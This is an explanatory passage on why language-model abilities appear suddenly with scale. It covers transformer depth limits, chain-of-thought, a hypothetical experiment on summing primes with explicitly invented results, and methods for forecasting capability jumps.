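A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before it produces a token. Under standard conjectures about computation, no fixed number of layers is enough to follow chains of unlimited length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate what a given depth can handle when the input length is limited. For example, a transformer with 32 layers can decide whether two points are connected in a network of up to 128 points, and one with 80 layers can do so for up to 2.1 billion. These results show that such transformers exist, but they don't rule out others of the same depth that could handle larger networks.

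They also prove that seven layers are enough to divide one small integer by another and find the remainder. A wide enough network could test several divisors at once, so depth alone probably doesn't stop a 32-layer model from recognising small primes. But training may not find such a solution.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training data networks need to answer multi-step questions. Their networks learned to answer two-step questions about invented people from 20,000 examples, but needed 200,000 for three steps and 2 million for four. The networks looked up one fact after another in successive layers, so the number of layers they needed also grew with the number of steps. Most of the extra data was needed to cover the growing number of possible combinations. When the first two relations were the same in every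 four-step question, 20,000 examples were enough.

Written reasoning removes the limit on steps, because the model can read each result it has written and continue from there. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that a single layer is then enough for any number of look-ups. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared direct answers with written reasoning in two Qwen2.5 models:

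| Test | Model size | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 7 billion | 23% | 91% |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 32 billion | 40% | 94% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 7 billion | 74% | 79% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 32 billion | 82% | 84% |

On the word problems, the larger model led by 17 points when both answered directly, but by 3 when both could write out their steps. Most of its advantage evidently came from being able to do more of the work without writing it out, not from knowing more arithmetic. Kurtulush points out that the formal limit that motivated the study applies only to impossibly long prompts, so the low direct scores don't show that the models had reached that limit.

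Models that reason before answering depend heavily on what they write. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) erased open models' written reasoning on competition mathematics before the models answered, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 points. Reordering the sentences did not reduce accuracy.

Written reasoning helps both a model that has too few layers and one that can't combine its components internally. In the study by Yu and colleagues, written reasoning cut failures to combine known facts by a factor of three to five. A researcher can tell the two causes apart by varying the task's length. A model with too few layers should manage short chains of steps and fail beyond a certain length, whereas a model that can't combine its components should fail even at two steps. Retraining the model without adding layers, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

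### Five causes and what they predict

The scoring metric and the random seed can also produce a jump, as earlier sections explained. These are the results to expect for sums of primes if only one of the five causes is at work:

| Cause | Scores on the components | Partial credit | Repeated runs of the small model | What helps the small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | Addition is good before the jump; primality jumps with the sums | Score for picking out primes also jumps | Almost all fail | Marking the primes, or teaching primality alone |
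| Failure to combine | Addition and primality are both good before the jump | No jump if each part earns credit separately | Most fail, but some may find the connection | Marking the primes, writing out the steps, or practice in combining |
| Too few steps | Good on short problems, worse on long ones | Credit falls as the problem gets longer | All fail beyond a similar length | Marking the primes, writing out the steps, or more layers |
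| Metric | Improve smoothly with size | The jump disappears | All score about the same | Any improvement in accuracy per number |
| Seed | Differ between runs of the same size | The jump remains | Some succeed and others fail | Another training run |

Marking the primes helps under three of the causes, because the model no longer has to recognise primes, connect that skill with addition, or use layers to do so. Teaching only primality is more informative, because it should do little for a model that already recognises primes.

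A real jump may have several causes. For example, a larger model may be more likely to learn primality with any given random seed, and an exact-match score may then exaggerate its advantage.

### An experiment on sums of primes

Suppose a laboratory trains models of four sizes on the same text, with ten seeds per size, and asks them to add up only the primes in lists of five four-digit numbers. Each number is equally likely to be a prime or a near-miss, meaning a composite with no prime factor below 10. All the models have the same limit on written reasoning. A model that adds every number is right only when all five are prime, which happens in 1 list out of 32, or about 3%.

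**Testing the components.** The laboratory first tests plain addition and primality separately. These average results are invented:

| Parameters | Adds a plain list | Tells primes from near-misses | Adds up the primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 90% | 50% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 94% | 51% | 3% |
| 2 billion | 95% | 97% | 82% |
| 4 billion | 97% | 99% | 92% |

This pattern fits a missing concept, because scores on primality and on the sums jump between the same two model sizes, while scores on addition barely change. The last column also matches the product rule. At 2 billion parameters, for instance, the model has to classify five numbers as prime or not and then add, and 0.97⁵ × 0.95 is 82%.

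Different primality scores would suggest other explanations. If the scores were 60%, 75%, 90% and 97%, the product rule would predict 7%, 22%, 56% and 83% for the sums, and there would be no jump in primality to explain. If the model with 1 billion parameters scored 97% on primality but still 3% on the sums, it would have both components but lack a way to combine them.

The ten seeds provide another check. Suppose three of the ten runs at 1 billion parameters learn primality. If learning the concept caused the jump, the same three should be able to add up primes.

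**Marking the primes.** Next, the laboratory puts a star next to each prime and asks the model with 1 billion parameters to add the starred numbers. If its score rises from 3% to nearly 94%, it can select numbers and add them. As a control, the laboratory stars the wrong numbers in some lists. A model that relies on the stars should add those numbers. If the stars don't help, the model lacks something besides primality, and learning primality alone could not have produced the jump at that size.

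The laboratory then fine-tunes a copy of this model to label single numbers as prime or not prime, without lists or sums, holding back half the numbers for testing. A second copy gets the same amount of practice in labelling an unrelated property, such as whether a number's digits add up to an even total. This shows how much extra training helps by itself.

If the first copy now labels 97% of the new numbers correctly and still adds as well as before, the product rule predicts 81% on sums of primes. A score near 81%, with the second copy still at 3%, would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. If the first copy has only memorised its training numbers, it will label the new ones no better than chance, and the laboratory will have to teach it differently before drawing any conclusion.

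If the copy recognises new primes but still scores 3% on the sums, it can't combine recognising primes with adding. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect this, because practice with single numbers may store the knowledge where addition can't use it. The laboratory can check by letting the copy write down the primes before adding them. It can also teach the copy to add the multiples of 7 in a list, which is practice in selecting and adding without primes. If either step raises the score on the sums to about 81%, the small model needed both the concept and a way to use it when adding, so the concept alone did not cause the jump.

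**Disabling the concept.** Finally, the laboratory erases primality from the activations of the 2-billion-parameter model, using the methods in the previous section. The model's scores should fall to 50% on primality and 3% on sums of primes, but hardly change on plain sums and sums of starred numbers. If the model still adds up the primes, it may hold the information elsewhere or use another method.

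A missing concept explains the jump only if teaching it to the small model improves performance and disabling it in the larger model reduces performance. The first result isn't enough because a small model might benefit from lessons in primality even if the larger one had improved by memorising sums. The second isn't enough either, since the larger model might depend on primality even if the small one also lacked several other things.

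The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be a small model that reliably distinguishes primes from numbers that only look prime, but can't add up the primes in a list. The hypothesis would also fail if removing every detectable trace of primality from the large model didn't lower its score, or if unrelated training helped the small model as much as training on primality.

### Forecasting a jump

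An explanation is more useful if it can predict when an ability will appear. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, developed a method that does not require knowing what the small model lacks. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes weaker models begin to improve at it, and that more fine-tuning data moves the starting point to weaker models still. They described the score as flat until the training loss *L* falls below a threshold *E*, and then as a straight line:

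score = *B* + *A* · max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0), where *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*

Here *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Setting *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model whose ordinary scores were close to guessing. They then compared its predictions with results from models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks they tested, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold. The method could predict jumps up to about four times the training compute ahead on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about twice ahead on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, and CoLA, which tests grammar.

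An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in model size. In another experiment, the researchers predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They converted this to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 would change the predicted size by a factor of about 2.8. Nobody can check this forecast without training a larger model on the same data. The four successful forecasts were for thresholds that larger models had already crossed.

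The method does not identify what a model gains at the threshold. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has. On MMLU, part of what a model gains may be an understanding of the multiple-choice format. Zhao and colleagues found that some small models had not learned this format.

Testing components separately might give earlier warning of a jump, particularly for long tasks, because by the product rule the score per number rises well before the score for whole lists. If the score per number is stuck at chance, however, researchers can't use it to predict when the jump will happen. It only suggests that the model won't get better at the sums until it gets better at recognizing primes.

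Good component scores can also raise false alarms. In Allen-Zhu's experiment, models with 8 billion parameters could find a stated birth year almost perfectly but still failed the two-step question. Similarly, the forecasts from function vectors became much less accurate when they used only simple tasks. A better early test might be to teach a small model the weak component and see whether the composite task improves. If it does, the remaining uncertainty is when larger models will learn that component by themselves. Nobody seems to have tested whether this beats Snell and colleagues' method.

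Forecasting is difficult even for tasks on which small models already do better than chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved predictably as training loss fell. On the other 28 (61%), scores got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Because the 61% includes all of these patterns, it is not an estimate of how often sudden gains occur.

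The details of a test can also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a smooth trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, apparently because its models were too similar in training loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss is a much more consistent guide to ability when the training data stays the same, so forecasts are more trustworthy within one family of models than across families. But a developer who adds many examples about primes to the next model's training data could make the jump happen earlier than the old curve predicts.
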